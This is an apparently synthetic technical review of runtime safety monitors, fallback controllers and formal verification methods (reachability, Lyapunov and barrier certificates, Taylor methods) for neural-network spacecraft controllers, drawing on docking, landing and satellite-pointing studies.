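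The scale of the test made the noise worse. One centimetre in the room represented 65 centimetres in space, so small measurement errors became large ones for the filter. Dunlap and colleagues suggest using control barrier functions that allow for disturbances, but they didn't test them.

Measured positions also made the policy's thrust commands erratic, and in two tests the drone drifted towards a wall. A monitor enforces only the limits its designers specify, and the spacecraft filter had no rule about walls. A second monitor, which the laboratory uses to protect its drones, intervened to prevent a crash.

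Computing time is another practical limit. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) timed the same kind of filter on four processors that a spacecraft might carry. The paper estimated that the inspection task needs a new command at most ten times a second, or once every 100 milliseconds. The table gives times for the filter alone on a radiation-tolerant processor, in runs that started from safe states.

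| Filter | Median time, ms | Longest time, ms |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Implicit, 20 predicted points | 5.6 | 8.7 |
| Discrete, 10-second step | 8.4 | 60,000 |

The discrete filter calculates safety at the end of a fixed time step, which makes its equations harder to solve. Its solver usually finished quickly, but in the worst cases the software cut it off after 60 seconds, more than three times as long as the earlier docking example allows. The median solve time is therefore a poor guide to whether a filter is fast enough.

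Dunlap and colleagues conclude that every filter except the discrete one met the 100-millisecond requirement on all the processors, but in their results the explicit filter's slowest run on one commercial NVIDIA board took 148 milliseconds, against a median of 4.4. The spread of the results suggests that only one of the 1,000 runs was this slow, perhaps because the operating system was busy with another task. A designer could handle such cases by preparing the fallback's command in advance and issuing it whenever the filter misses its deadline, though this would occasionally cause a needless intervention.

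### Policies that come to depend on the monitor

Engineers can also run a monitor during training to prevent crashes, but the policy may then never learn to avoid danger on its own. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 policies on three simulated tasks and tested them with the monitor on and off. Docking counted as a success if the craft came within 20 metres of the target at less than 0.2 metres a second.

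The results below are for policies trained with an implicit switching monitor and PPO, the algorithm APIARY also used. In some runs, the policy lost a little reward whenever the monitor intervened.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success, monitor on | Success, monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
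| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The drop from 92 to 34 per cent is the clearest sign that the policy depends on the monitor. Ordinary tests would hardly reveal this dependence, because if the monitor failed on one flight in 100, the policy's overall success rate would fall only from 92 to 91.4 per cent. Hamilton and colleagues found that dependence also varied with the random starting point of training, so one independent policy doesn't show that the next will be independent.

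Penalties made policies less likely to depend on the monitor but didn't prevent it. Training without a monitor and penalising the policy for breaking the safety rules succeeded most consistently. That is acceptable in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. For training that has to stay safe throughout, Hamilton and colleagues recommend a monitor with a penalty for interventions. Among the monitors, explicit switching worked best, possibly because it intervenes late and lets the policy explore more.

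A recent training method has produced policies that depend less on the safety filter. In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) trained a four-legged robot to walk between obstacles. Their filter predicts the path the robot would take if it began to stop now, and checks 20 moments along that path against each of 120 lidar readings. It combines those 2,400 checks into one condition that the computer can solve with a formula. During training, the algorithm calculates how the filter would alter each command, so the policy can adjust to it. On the training maps, the robot succeeded in 99.7 per cent of trials with the filter on and 95.1 per cent with it off.

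Unfamiliar maps were much harder. The table gives success rates in simulation, with the filter on for every method that had one.

| Method | Slightly changed maps | Moderately changed | Greatly changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 34.2% | 20.8% | 17.4% |
| Filter that checks present clearance only | 69.0% | 48.4% | 33.8% |
| Same stopping check, slower solver | 99.4% | 75.0% | 67.4% |
| SAFTER | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% |

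The large gain comes from checking whether the robot can still stop, which supports the distinction between the constraint set and the safe set. Yet SAFTER still collided, fell or touched a wall in 38.6 per cent of trials on the most changed map. On a real robot, it succeeded in 22 of 30 trials on one map and 23 of 30 on another, compared with 19 and 5 for the best competing methods.

Cinun and Hu prove that their filter keeps the robot safe if the filter acts continuously and the robot moves as a simple model predicts. The proof covers only the sampled moments along the stopping path. The real controller updates ten times a second, and its safety model describes the robot's position on a flat plane but not its balance. Cinun and Hu don't say how many failures each of these gaps caused.

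They also found that discouraging interventions could backfire. Removing the reward for needing fewer corrections raised success on the most changed map from 61.4 to 76.2 per cent, although it lowered success on the least changed one and caused some trials to run out of time. Hamilton and colleagues' penalty made controllers less dependent on interventions in familiar tasks. The right penalty may therefore depend on how far flight conditions will differ from training, though no one has tested this on a spacecraft.

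### Shields that intervene too much, and limits that bend

A monitor that returns control too early can chatter, switching control back and forth, but one that keeps control can stop a good controller from finishing its work. *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) reports this problem in AMPLE-GNC, a simulated system that includes a controller able to infer actuator faults from the spacecraft's motion and adjust its commands accordingly.

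Within the range of faults used in training, Shojaei's controller recovered from 97.8 per cent of faults that reversed an actuator's direction and 94.4 per cent of those that changed its strength. Neither an ordinary proportional-derivative controller nor a single policy trained from scratch to do the whole job recovered from any. The best conventional adaptive controller recovered from 55 per cent of the changes in strength. Beyond the training range, a retrained version of Shojaei's controller succeeded 57 to 67 per cent of the time. Four times as much data from inside the range made the results worse, so a wider variety of faults mattered more than extra examples.

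AMPLE-GNC also has a shield that checks nine safety rules and can put the craft into a safe hold. The first version of the shield stayed engaged once a rule triggered it. A craft with a newly reversed actuator may swing the wrong way while the controller identifies the fault, so the shield could take over just before the controller recovered. Shojaei therefore gave the controller a deadline for recovery, calculated with conformal prediction, the method Chenni and colleagues used to set regions for satellite poses. The shield engages if the controller misses the deadline. By Shojaei's measure, this left the controller 94.5 per cent autonomous, and the shield still caught failures to recover.

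The deadline has to be shorter than the time to hazard, which is easier for a satellite turning in open space than for a docking craft with 19 seconds to spare. The deadline is also based on past recoveries, so recovery from an unfamiliar fault could take longer and still be possible.

A shield can't correct a misunderstanding of the task either, because a plan can satisfy every safety rule and still send the spacecraft to the wrong place. AMPLE-GNC includes a small language model that turns written instructions into formal plans. Its output always had a valid format, but with new phrasings it produced exactly the right plan only 38 per cent of the time, or 48 per cent after training on more varied wording.

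Another design gives the trained component no direct control of the thrusters. *AI-Augmented Model Predictive Control for Safe and Adaptive Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (Sportelli, Barr and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which model predictive control chooses every thrust command within fixed thruster limits. A data-driven layer only adjusts the controller's settings, such as how strongly it pursues the target or avoids another craft. The team tested the system in a competition based on the video game Kerbal Space Program, where a pursuer had to reach an evasive target while a guard tried to interfere. The system won the final phase and succeeded more often than versions with fixed settings. A game is weak evidence of how the system would perform on a real spacecraft, but the opponents' manoeuvres made it a demanding test of adaptation.

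The keep-out zone around the guard was a soft limit. The controller could enter it by a distance s if it accepted a penalty of λs², which prevented the calculation from failing when no path satisfied every limit. A penalty of this form also permits intrusions that the craft could have avoided. If each metre inside the zone improves the rest of the score by w, the best choice is

s = w/(2λ)

Raising the safety penalty λ makes the intrusion s smaller but never zero. The data-driven layer can change λ, and halving it would double s. Sportelli and colleagues offer a control barrier function as an optional extra filter. For a crewed docking, such a firm limit would have to be mandatory, and the adaptive layer should not be able to change it.

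### What the guarantee assumes

Mathematically, a monitor that keeps h at zero or above prevents a collision whatever the network does. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026), a review, describes the conditions for one such guarantee, which Abate and colleagues demonstrated on a ground test rig. The motion model must be accurate, disturbances must stay within a known bound, the actuators must perform within their stated limits, and engineers must have verified that the fallback's destination is safe.

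Designers can build allowances for error into the calculation. If ε is the largest distance error, δ the largest speed error and w the strongest unexpected push towards the target, a cautious version of the docking rule is

h = 2(a − w)(d − ε) − (v + δ)²

With allowances of 5 metres, 0.05 metres a second and 0.005 metres per second squared, the maximum measured speed allowed at 20 metres falls modestly, from 1.41 to 1.11 metres a second. But the rule also stops the craft at a measured distance of 5 metres, which prevents docking. To dock, the craft needs a distance sensor whose worst error shrinks to centimetres near the target.

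A trustworthy value for ε is hard to find. According to the review, a navigation filter's covariance, the spread of errors that the filter predicts, doesn't provide the necessary bound. A pose network's average error doesn't either, because its largest errors can be hundreds of times greater. Chenni and colleagues' tests on photographs showed that confidence regions can also be misleading.

A lower speed limit protects the craft without requiring an exact error bound. The AFRL group's docking rule allows 0.28 metres a second at 20 metres, and their craft could stop from that speed in half a metre. If its distance estimate were 5 metres too long, it would make contact at no more than about 0.22 metres a second. The limit also makes the approach slower. The last 100 metres take about four and a half minutes, compared with 49 seconds if the same craft braked at the last possible moment.

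An independent sensor, which DART's collision avoidance lacked, can reduce the error at the source. If a camera measures 20 metres and a lidar measures 15, a docking monitor can use the shorter distance and reduce the speed limit from 1.41 to 1.22 metres a second. If the lidar is wrong, the craft loses only some time, though repeated false readings could prevent it from docking. Using the shorter distance would be dangerous on a lander such as HAKUTO-R, which ran out of fuel because its estimated altitude was too low.

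Actuator faults affect the fallback directly. If the thrusters deliver only 80 per cent of their expected braking in the original example, the craft reaches the target at 0.63 metres a second. If they push in the wrong direction, like the reversed actuators in Shojaei's tests, the craft speeds up to 2 metres a second. The monitor can compare the measured deceleration with the commanded one, but with speed measurements accurate to 0.05 metres a second, a 20 per cent loss would take about five seconds to detect, and the craft would travel 6.6 metres in that time. A short test firing at a safe distance would find the fault earlier and use only a little fuel, and a separate set of thrusters would give the fallback another way to stop.

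The monitor's own software can also fail. *GURU* describes experience from nuclear plants, where the main common-cause concern is a software fault shared by every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs. For a spacecraft, that suggests separate code on a separate processor for the monitor and the fallback, which adds weight, power use and testing. Running both on the same computer as the network would save weight and power, but a single crash could then disable all three.

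### A fallback for each phase of the mission

A fallback command that is safe in one mission phase can be disastrous in the next. LeLaR's Safety Cage could stop the actuators because its satellite had nothing nearby to collide with. The table lists plausible fallback commands for other phases.

| Phase | Possible fallback | What could make it unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Distant approach | Enter a parking orbit around the target | A velocity error or other nearby craft |
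| Last metres before docking | Back away along the approach path | Too little room to stop |
| After the latches catch | Hold still, or release and then retreat | Firing thrusters while still attached |
| Powered lunar descent | Land or return to orbit with conventional guidance | Too little height or fuel |
| Cabin air control | Run the removal equipment at a fixed rate | Equipment that won't start |

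In their docking study, Dunlap and colleagues rank fallbacks by severity. Plan A is the main controller. Under Plan B, a monitor corrects individual commands and returns control as soon as it can. Plan C sends the craft to a parking orbit and keeps it there until some condition is met or an operator has investigated. Plan D is meant only to prevent the loss of the spacecraft, for example by turning its solar panels to the Sun and its antenna to Earth.

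A parking orbit takes advantage of the fact that two craft in slightly different orbits can circle each other without using fuel. In the AFRL simulation, n is the rate at which the target orbits the Earth, 0.001027 radians a second. If the craft is at height x directly above the target, it will follow a closed loop around it when its speed along the orbit, relative to the target, is

−2nx

At 100 metres, that means moving backwards at 0.21 metres a second. The craft then completes a loop every 102 minutes.

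This fallback also depends on the state estimate. A velocity error of δ along the orbit makes the whole loop drift at 3δ, so an error of 1 centimetre a second moves it by 184 metres per revolution. The loop extends 200 metres ahead of the target and 200 metres behind, so after one revolution the craft could pass close to the target. While it waited, the craft would need an occasional correction, and therefore a working navigation system.

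After contact, the monitor needs different rules. The review of space robotics lists grip strength, the load on the joint and the combined motion of both vehicles as the quantities to watch once a robot has caught a satellite. The distance rule no longer applies, and a retreat that was safe a second earlier could damage the latches. The monitor therefore needs a reliable signal that contact has occurred. A false signal could make a docking monitor drop its speed limit while the craft was still approaching, much as a false altitude made Schiaparelli start its final landing steps too early.

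During a landing, the safe set depends on fuel as well as height and speed. The lander in the earlier example takes 10 seconds to stop from 30 metres a second. Over the Moon, the engine must also counter gravity, so stopping requires fuel for about 46 metres a second of speed change. Each second of hovering afterwards uses enough fuel for another 1.6 metres a second. A monitor that checks only height and speed could switch to a fallback that stops the lander and then runs out of fuel. Returning to orbit from near the surface takes about 1,700 metres a second, so only a vehicle that carries enough fuel for the ascent has this option.

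The switch to a fallback controller can be slower for cabin air. In the earlier example of a 100-cubic-metre cabin, carbon dioxide would take 43 minutes to rise from 2.5 to 3 mmHg after removal stopped, so the fallback should be working within that time. The fallback also needs its own carbon dioxide sensor, because relying on the drifting sensor described earlier would delay the switch by months.

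Equipment that sits unused may jam, as spare pumps on the space station did, and fail to start when the monitor triggers it. Running the fallback regularly would reveal such faults early, but changeovers can also cause damage. A valve that stalled during a routine changeover on the station destroyed a blower. Engineers would have to choose a test interval that balances these risks, and the published records contain too few failures for them to calculate it with confidence.

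## Proofs and assurance standards before flight

Before launch, engineers usually use Monte Carlo analysis to look for bad commands, as Schiaparelli's team did. ESA's *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) explains that this method leaves the states between its random samples untested.

Suppose a docking craft has four state variables, two for position and two for velocity, and its policy fails only in a region that covers 1 per cent of each variable's range. That region contains 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million, of the possible states. A test with 4,000 random starts has about a 0.004 per cent chance of including a start in the region. Each simulated flight passes through many states, so the chance of finding the region is higher than that, but no number of successful runs can rule it out.

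A proof covers every state in a region at once. Engineers give a network, a set of inputs and a condition that the output must meet to a program called a verifier, which searches the set for an input that breaks the condition. If the verifier can show that none exists, the condition holds for the whole set. If it finds one, engineers can add that counterexample to the training data.

Controllers are harder to verify than image classifiers because each command affects the next input. To check 50 steps directly, the verifier has to link 50 copies of the network. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise, so each neuron is either on or off. A network with 40 of them has up to 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, on-off patterns at a single step. Verifiers can exclude most patterns without examining each one, but in the worst case the work grows exponentially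 with the number of neurons.

### Enclosing every possible future

A one-dimensional example shows how engineers avoid checking each state separately. A craft is x metres from its target. At each step, the policy tries to halve the distance but can miss by up to 0.1 metres in either direction:

next x = 0.5x + e, where e is between −0.1 and 0.1

Reachability analysis calculates a region that contains every possible next state, then repeats the calculation from that region. For example, it might show that a craft within r metres of its target will be within 0.5r + 0.1 metres after the next step.

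| Step | Greatest possible distance, m |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 4.10 |
| 2 | 2.15 |
| 3 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.44 |

A craft that starts anywhere within 8 metres is within half a metre after five steps. The region it could be in keeps shrinking towards a radius of 0.2 metres, where the possible error cancels the improvement from each step.

In a realistic problem, the exact region of reachable states has a complicated shape, so engineers enclose it in a simpler one. The enclosure includes some states that no craft can reach, and the calculation carries these into each later step. Over many steps, the enclosure can grow even while every real trajectory approaches the target.

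A Lyapunov certificate is a function V that assigns a number to each state and falls by at least a fixed amount at every step until the craft reaches its goal. In the example, V can be the distance to the target. When the craft is more than 0.5 metres away, the distance falls by at least 0.15 metres a step, so a craft starting at 8 metres must arrive within 7.5/0.15 = 50 steps. This bound is ten times looser than the one from reachability, but engineers only have to check a single step from each state instead of following many steps into the future.

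A barrier certificate shows that a craft never enters a forbidden region. V must be low at every starting state and high at every forbidden one, and no step may carry the craft from low values to high ones. If anything beyond 9 metres is forbidden, the distance also works as V, because it never rises above its starting value while the craft is outside the goal. The control barrier functions used by runtime monitors enforce a similar condition during flight.

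Some useful properties take several steps to hold. Suppose a craft 10 metres from its target is drifting away at 0.1 metres a second, and its thrusters accelerate it back at 0.05 metres per second squared. Its distance grows for two seconds, returns to 10 metres after four, and is below 10 metres after five. A proof that the distance falls at every step would fail, although the craft is behaving well. With k-induction, the argument can span k steps, and engineers can increase k until the proof succeeds.

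### The 2024 docking proofs

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, applied such certificates to a simulated docking task that earlier methods had failed to verify. A 12-kilogram craft with thrusters of up to 1 newton in each of two directions had to reach a square 0.7 metres wide around its target. At distance d, its speed could not exceed

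0.2 + 0.0021d

metres a second. They first tested several sizes of network in 4,000 random simulations each. Most sizes docked almost every time, but obeying the speed limit was harder. Networks with two layers of 16 neurons obeyed it in 30 per cent of trials, two layers of 32 in 5 per cent, two layers of 64 in 100 per cent and two layers of 200 in 92 per cent. A larger network was therefore not reliably safer.

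For the proofs, Mandal and colleagues chose a policy with two hidden layers of 20 neurons and trained a second network, with two layers of 30, to act as the certificate V. A verifier called Marabou then searched for states where V did not meet the required conditions. They added points near each counterexample to the training data and repeated the process until Marabou found no more counterexamples or 12 hours had passed.

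| Method | Largest starting square verified | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain certificate | 2 m wide | 1 of 5 |
| Certificate with fixed values in the goal and forbidden regions | 6 m wide | 2 of 5 |
| Chain of five certificates | 22 m wide | 5 of 5 |

Fixing V in the goal and forbidden regions left the network less to learn, and the chain made each problem smaller. One proof showed that the first policy could dock from a small square, the next that the second policy could reach states from which the first would succeed, and so on outwards. Mandal and colleagues produced the five-stage proof in a little over nine hours. A spacecraft would have to carry all five policies and switch between them. Even the 22-metre square covers less than 1 per cent of the area within 150 metres of the target, the starting distance in the original task.

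The proof guarantees arrival but gives almost no useful limit on how long it takes. V only has to fall by 0.0000001 at each step, so a fall from 1 to 0 could take 10 million steps. Simulated approaches with most of the larger networks took 50 to 60 steps. The proof therefore doesn't rule out the craft running out of fuel on the way.

*Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) uses machine-checked proofs that docking finishes within N steps. The certificate describes a region that shrinks as the craft approaches, and a program searches for a lower N. Random changes gave a median N of 152, about 100 steps more than a conventional optimisation method. However, the model sets no limit on thrust, so the guaranteed docking time could require more thrust than any real craft can produce.

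Engineers also have to choose the right property to prove. The speed limit in Mandal and colleagues' task allows contact at 0.2 metres a second, more than two and a half times the speed in Hinkel's plan for Orion. The model also leaves out the craft's orientation, so the proof can't show that the craft arrives within the docking mechanism's capture envelope.

### What failed on the same problem

*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Newell and colleagues, 2024) describes the other methods the group tried. With k-induction, they proved that either the distance or the speed is lower after some number of steps. The drifting craft in the earlier example meets this condition after one step, because its speed falls while its distance is still growing. Its speed can't keep falling forever, so the craft must eventually start to approach.

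The proof covered positions up to 25 metres from the target along each axis and speeds up to 0.2 metres a second in each direction. The group split this region into 71 parts, which needed between 1 and 12 steps. Half the parts took less than two seconds of computing, but the slowest took 72 minutes. The parts near the target were generally the hardest.

This doesn't prove that the craft docks. The group would also have to show that the craft keeps getting closer once it starts to approach, which they left for future work. A craft that exceeded 0.2 metres a second in either direction would leave the region they had checked.

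The original benchmark's network, with two layers of 256 neurons, failed the k-induction test in many regions. In one counterexample, the spacecraft flew steadily away from the target before turning back. Mandal and colleagues therefore made verification easier by using smaller layers and ReLU neurons, removing two inputs, and rewarding a measure of distance that the verifier could handle. The smaller layers may barely reduce performance on this task, since networks with only 16 neurons in each layer docked the spacecraft in every simulation, but a harder task might need a network too large to verify.

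Reachability analysis didn't work on this problem. The group could not find a sequence of enclosures that ended inside the goal when working forwards, and struggled to calculate large enough sets of earlier states when working backwards. They also divided the states into a grid and recorded which cells a craft could reach from which others. Every cell appeared to have a route out of the grid, because the method joined steps from different starting points into paths that no single craft would follow. Polar coordinates made distance easier to express but made the equations of motion too complicated for the group's tools.

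### Taylor polynomials and a flight to Mars

Evans and Armellin (2026), in *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*, replace the separate simulated flights with polynomials. They put the trained network into the equations of motion and calculate how the outcome depends on δ, the difference between the actual and planned starting positions:

outcome = P(δ) + R(δ)

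P is a polynomial, and R is the error from leaving out higher-order terms. If R is too large, the method halves the region in the direction that contributes most to the error, then calculates a new polynomial for each half. With the fourth-order polynomials in this study, each halving reduces the estimated bound on R by a factor of 2⁵, or 32.

To bound P, they scale δ to lie between −1 and 1 and add up the largest possible contribution of each term. For example,

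P = 0.6 + 0.3δ − 0.2δ²

has an upper bound of 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.1. Its true maximum is only 0.71, because the terms can't all reach their extremes together. If the safety limit were 1, the method would reject this region even though every start in it is safe. Smaller regions give tighter bounds and fewer false rejections.

| | Rendezvous | Earth to Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 5 layers of 32 neurons | 5 layers of 64 neurons |
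| Starting region | 110 by 300 m | 250,000 by 250,000 by 50,000 km |
| Planned flight time | 3.3 hours | 1,114 days |
| Parts after splitting | 35 | 478 |
| Result | 92.2% of the region assessed as safe | Large areas assessed as unsafe |

In the rendezvous, the craft had to pass close to the target at low relative speed. Evans and Armellin combined the two errors into one score with a limit of 1:

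L = ½[(position error/5 m)² + (velocity error/0.01 m/s)²]

A craft with no velocity error could therefore miss by 7.1 metres and still pass. Five of the 35 parts exceeded the limit. The worst bound was 2.33, and the worst results came from one edge of the starting region. Operators could use a map of these results to decide where to hand control to the network.

For the Mars flight, the measure was the spacecraft's speed relative to Mars as it entered the region where the planet's gravity dominates. The limit was 10 per cent above the highest speed in 10,000 simulated optimal flights, so this part of the assessment still depended on sampling. In two directions, the method marked even a tiny deviation from the planned start as unsafe. Evans and Armellin suggest that the controller may be inadequate and need retraining.

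The method uses the worst bound for each part, so the result doesn't mean that a tiny deviation would cause a large change in arrival speed. Using smaller parts would show more precisely where the problem begins.

The method also falls short of a strict proof, because Evans and Armellin estimate R by measuring how quickly the polynomial's coefficients shrink and assuming that the trend continues. An unusually large later term could break that assumption. They also varied only the starting position, so the results don't cover errors in initial velocity.

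### How large a controller engineers can verify

The number of neurons is a poor measure of how hard a controller is to verify, because the difficulty also depends on the number of inputs, the size of the region, the length of the flight and the strictness of the guarantee. Mandal and colleagues gave a strict guarantee, with no fixed time limit, for small policies with four inputs. Evans and Armellin assessed a network with 320 hidden neurons and seven inputs over a flight of about three years, but only by estimating R.

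The number of inputs is often the main obstacle. A method that divides each input's range into ten parts produces 10,000 combinations for four inputs, but would produce 10³⁹ for the 39 inputs of InnoCube's policy. Methods that split ranges only where necessary do much better, but they may not work for every flight controller.

Researchers are also working on larger networks. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a version of the docking problem in which a network with two layers of 256 neurons adds a correction to a conventional controller. *Closing the Loop* (2026) applies branch-and-bound to nonlinear systems controlled by networks. This method repeatedly divides a problem and bounds each part.

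In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) describe providing guarantees for large groups of linked controllers as a fundamental challenge. Their method reuses a certificate when two groups have the same structure, and they tested it on teams of robots and lines of vehicles. Life support is also a set of linked controllers, but its parts differ from one another. Separate proofs for an air processor and a water processor would not cover a fault that passes from one to the other.

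### The assumptions behind a proof

In the one-dimensional example, a small measurement error can invalidate the conclusion that every craft ends up within half a metre of the target. If the sensor has a constant bias of 0.4 metres, the policy corrects the wrong distance, and the craft can settle up to 0.6 metres from the target while the sensor reads within 0.2 metres of zero. The calculation is correct, but it wrongly assumes that the sensor is accurate.

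Engineers can account for some thruster errors in the proof. If worn thrusters deliver only 60 per cent of each intended movement, the greatest possible distance changes from r to 0.7r + 0.1 metres at each step, and the craft needs 11 steps instead of five to come within half a metre. A proof for every thruster strength from 60 to 100 per cent would cover this wear, but not a reversed thruster, which would push the craft further away at every step.

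Proofs like these are harder to write for policies that use camera images, because the docking policies they cover receive position and velocity as exact numbers. For an image-based policy, engineers would need to describe every picture the camera could take at each position, including all possible glare, shadows and damaged surfaces. They could instead assume a maximum error for a separate network that estimates pose, but finding a trustworthy maximum is as hard for a proof as it is for a runtime monitor.

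Proofs and earlier tests apply only to particular weights, so retraining invalidates both. A proof that takes nine hours to compute is also too slow for a network that updates itself during a docking approach. A flipped bit can also invalidate a proof by changing a verified weight.

### Binding rules and advice

A spacecraft developer has to treat requirements and recommendations differently. NASA's human-rating standard sets requirements, including rules on crew override, for the agency's crewed spacecraft, while the machine-learning handbook that InnoCube's team followed offers guidance. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization issues standards, which a customer can make binding in a contract, and handbooks, which explain good practice.

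Similarly, in aviation, airworthiness directives such as those that followed the A320 incident are legally binding, but a regulator's concept paper or roadmap can only indicate what future rules might require.

The Inter-Agency GNC V&V Working Group's 2024 paper is also advice. It recommends developing an algorithm and the methods for validating it together, ideally with a mathematical proof, and starting this work early in a project. The group considers reachability and barrier functions promising measures for advanced control systems. To encourage their use, it was preparing three benchmark problems and proposed an international competition.

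*GURU*, by the company that developed the system of that name, draws on documents from nuclear power, aviation and space to list five requirements for AI in safety-critical work:

- a validated reference that makes the final decision
- an independent check on every consequential action
- a way to handle uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs
- a person who can override the system
- a documented lifecycle

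The company built its product to this pattern, so it has an interest in presenting the pattern as a consensus. It acknowledges that the documents differ in status and don't form a single certification system.

A useful lifecycle record would show how the proof applies to the vehicle that flies. It would define the operating range, including lighting, equipment wear and sensor errors as well as position and speed. It would also identify the source of the training data, so that engineers could find every model affected by a mistake such as DART's simulation of a perfect GPS receiver. A failure analysis would cover partial faults as well as complete ones. If engineers changed the network, a sensor or the surrounding software, they would use the record to decide which proofs and tests to repeat.

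### Staged testing of a satellite controller

In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) describe incremental testing as another way to build evidence before flight. They consider formal verification impractical for complex spacecraft control because it is limited to small state spaces and short time horizons. The Mars example suggests that long flights can be analysed, but not yet with a strict guarantee.

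The network chose where a small satellite should point a sensor, and the satellite's attitude control system carried out the turn. The sensor had to stay within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. When it could not do both, avoiding the Sun came first.

| Stage | What was real | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Basic simulation | Nothing beyond the network | Thousands |
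| Processor in the loop | Spacecraft processor | 10 |
| Hardware in the loop | Processor and attitude control hardware | 8 |
| Orbit | The whole satellite | Flight test |

The team also ran a more detailed simulation between the first two stages. At every stage, the network's commands affected its next input, which doesn't happen when a test replays recorded data or runs in shadow mode.

The ten processor tests found two problems that the team had not resolved in simulation. The network sent new commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns, and the software contained an error in calculating the pointing commands.

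In orbit, the network turned the sensor away from its target as the Sun approached and kept it outside the 45-degree limit. The simulated attitude was usually within 5 degrees of the real one, with larger differences after big turns. Hobbs and colleagues made this comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions. It shows that their simulators represented the satellite well, but it was not a prediction.

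The team also tested BetterNet, a statistical watchdog that predicts the network's performance from its internal signals. On the flight data, the predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the sensor left its 30-degree pointing limit at about 1,250 seconds. That much warning would be valuable, but this was one event in conditions similar to the simulations used to build the watchdog. BetterNet has not been tested under unfamiliar conditions.

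The hardware tests didn't include faulty sensors or actuators, and the team left a full analysis of the runtime safety filter for later work. A crewed vehicle would need both the fault tests and the analysis before flight. Hobbs and colleagues expect future missions to retrain networks on the ground and upload new versions periodically, and they say the steps for verifying such updates are not yet established. Each new version would need its own tests.
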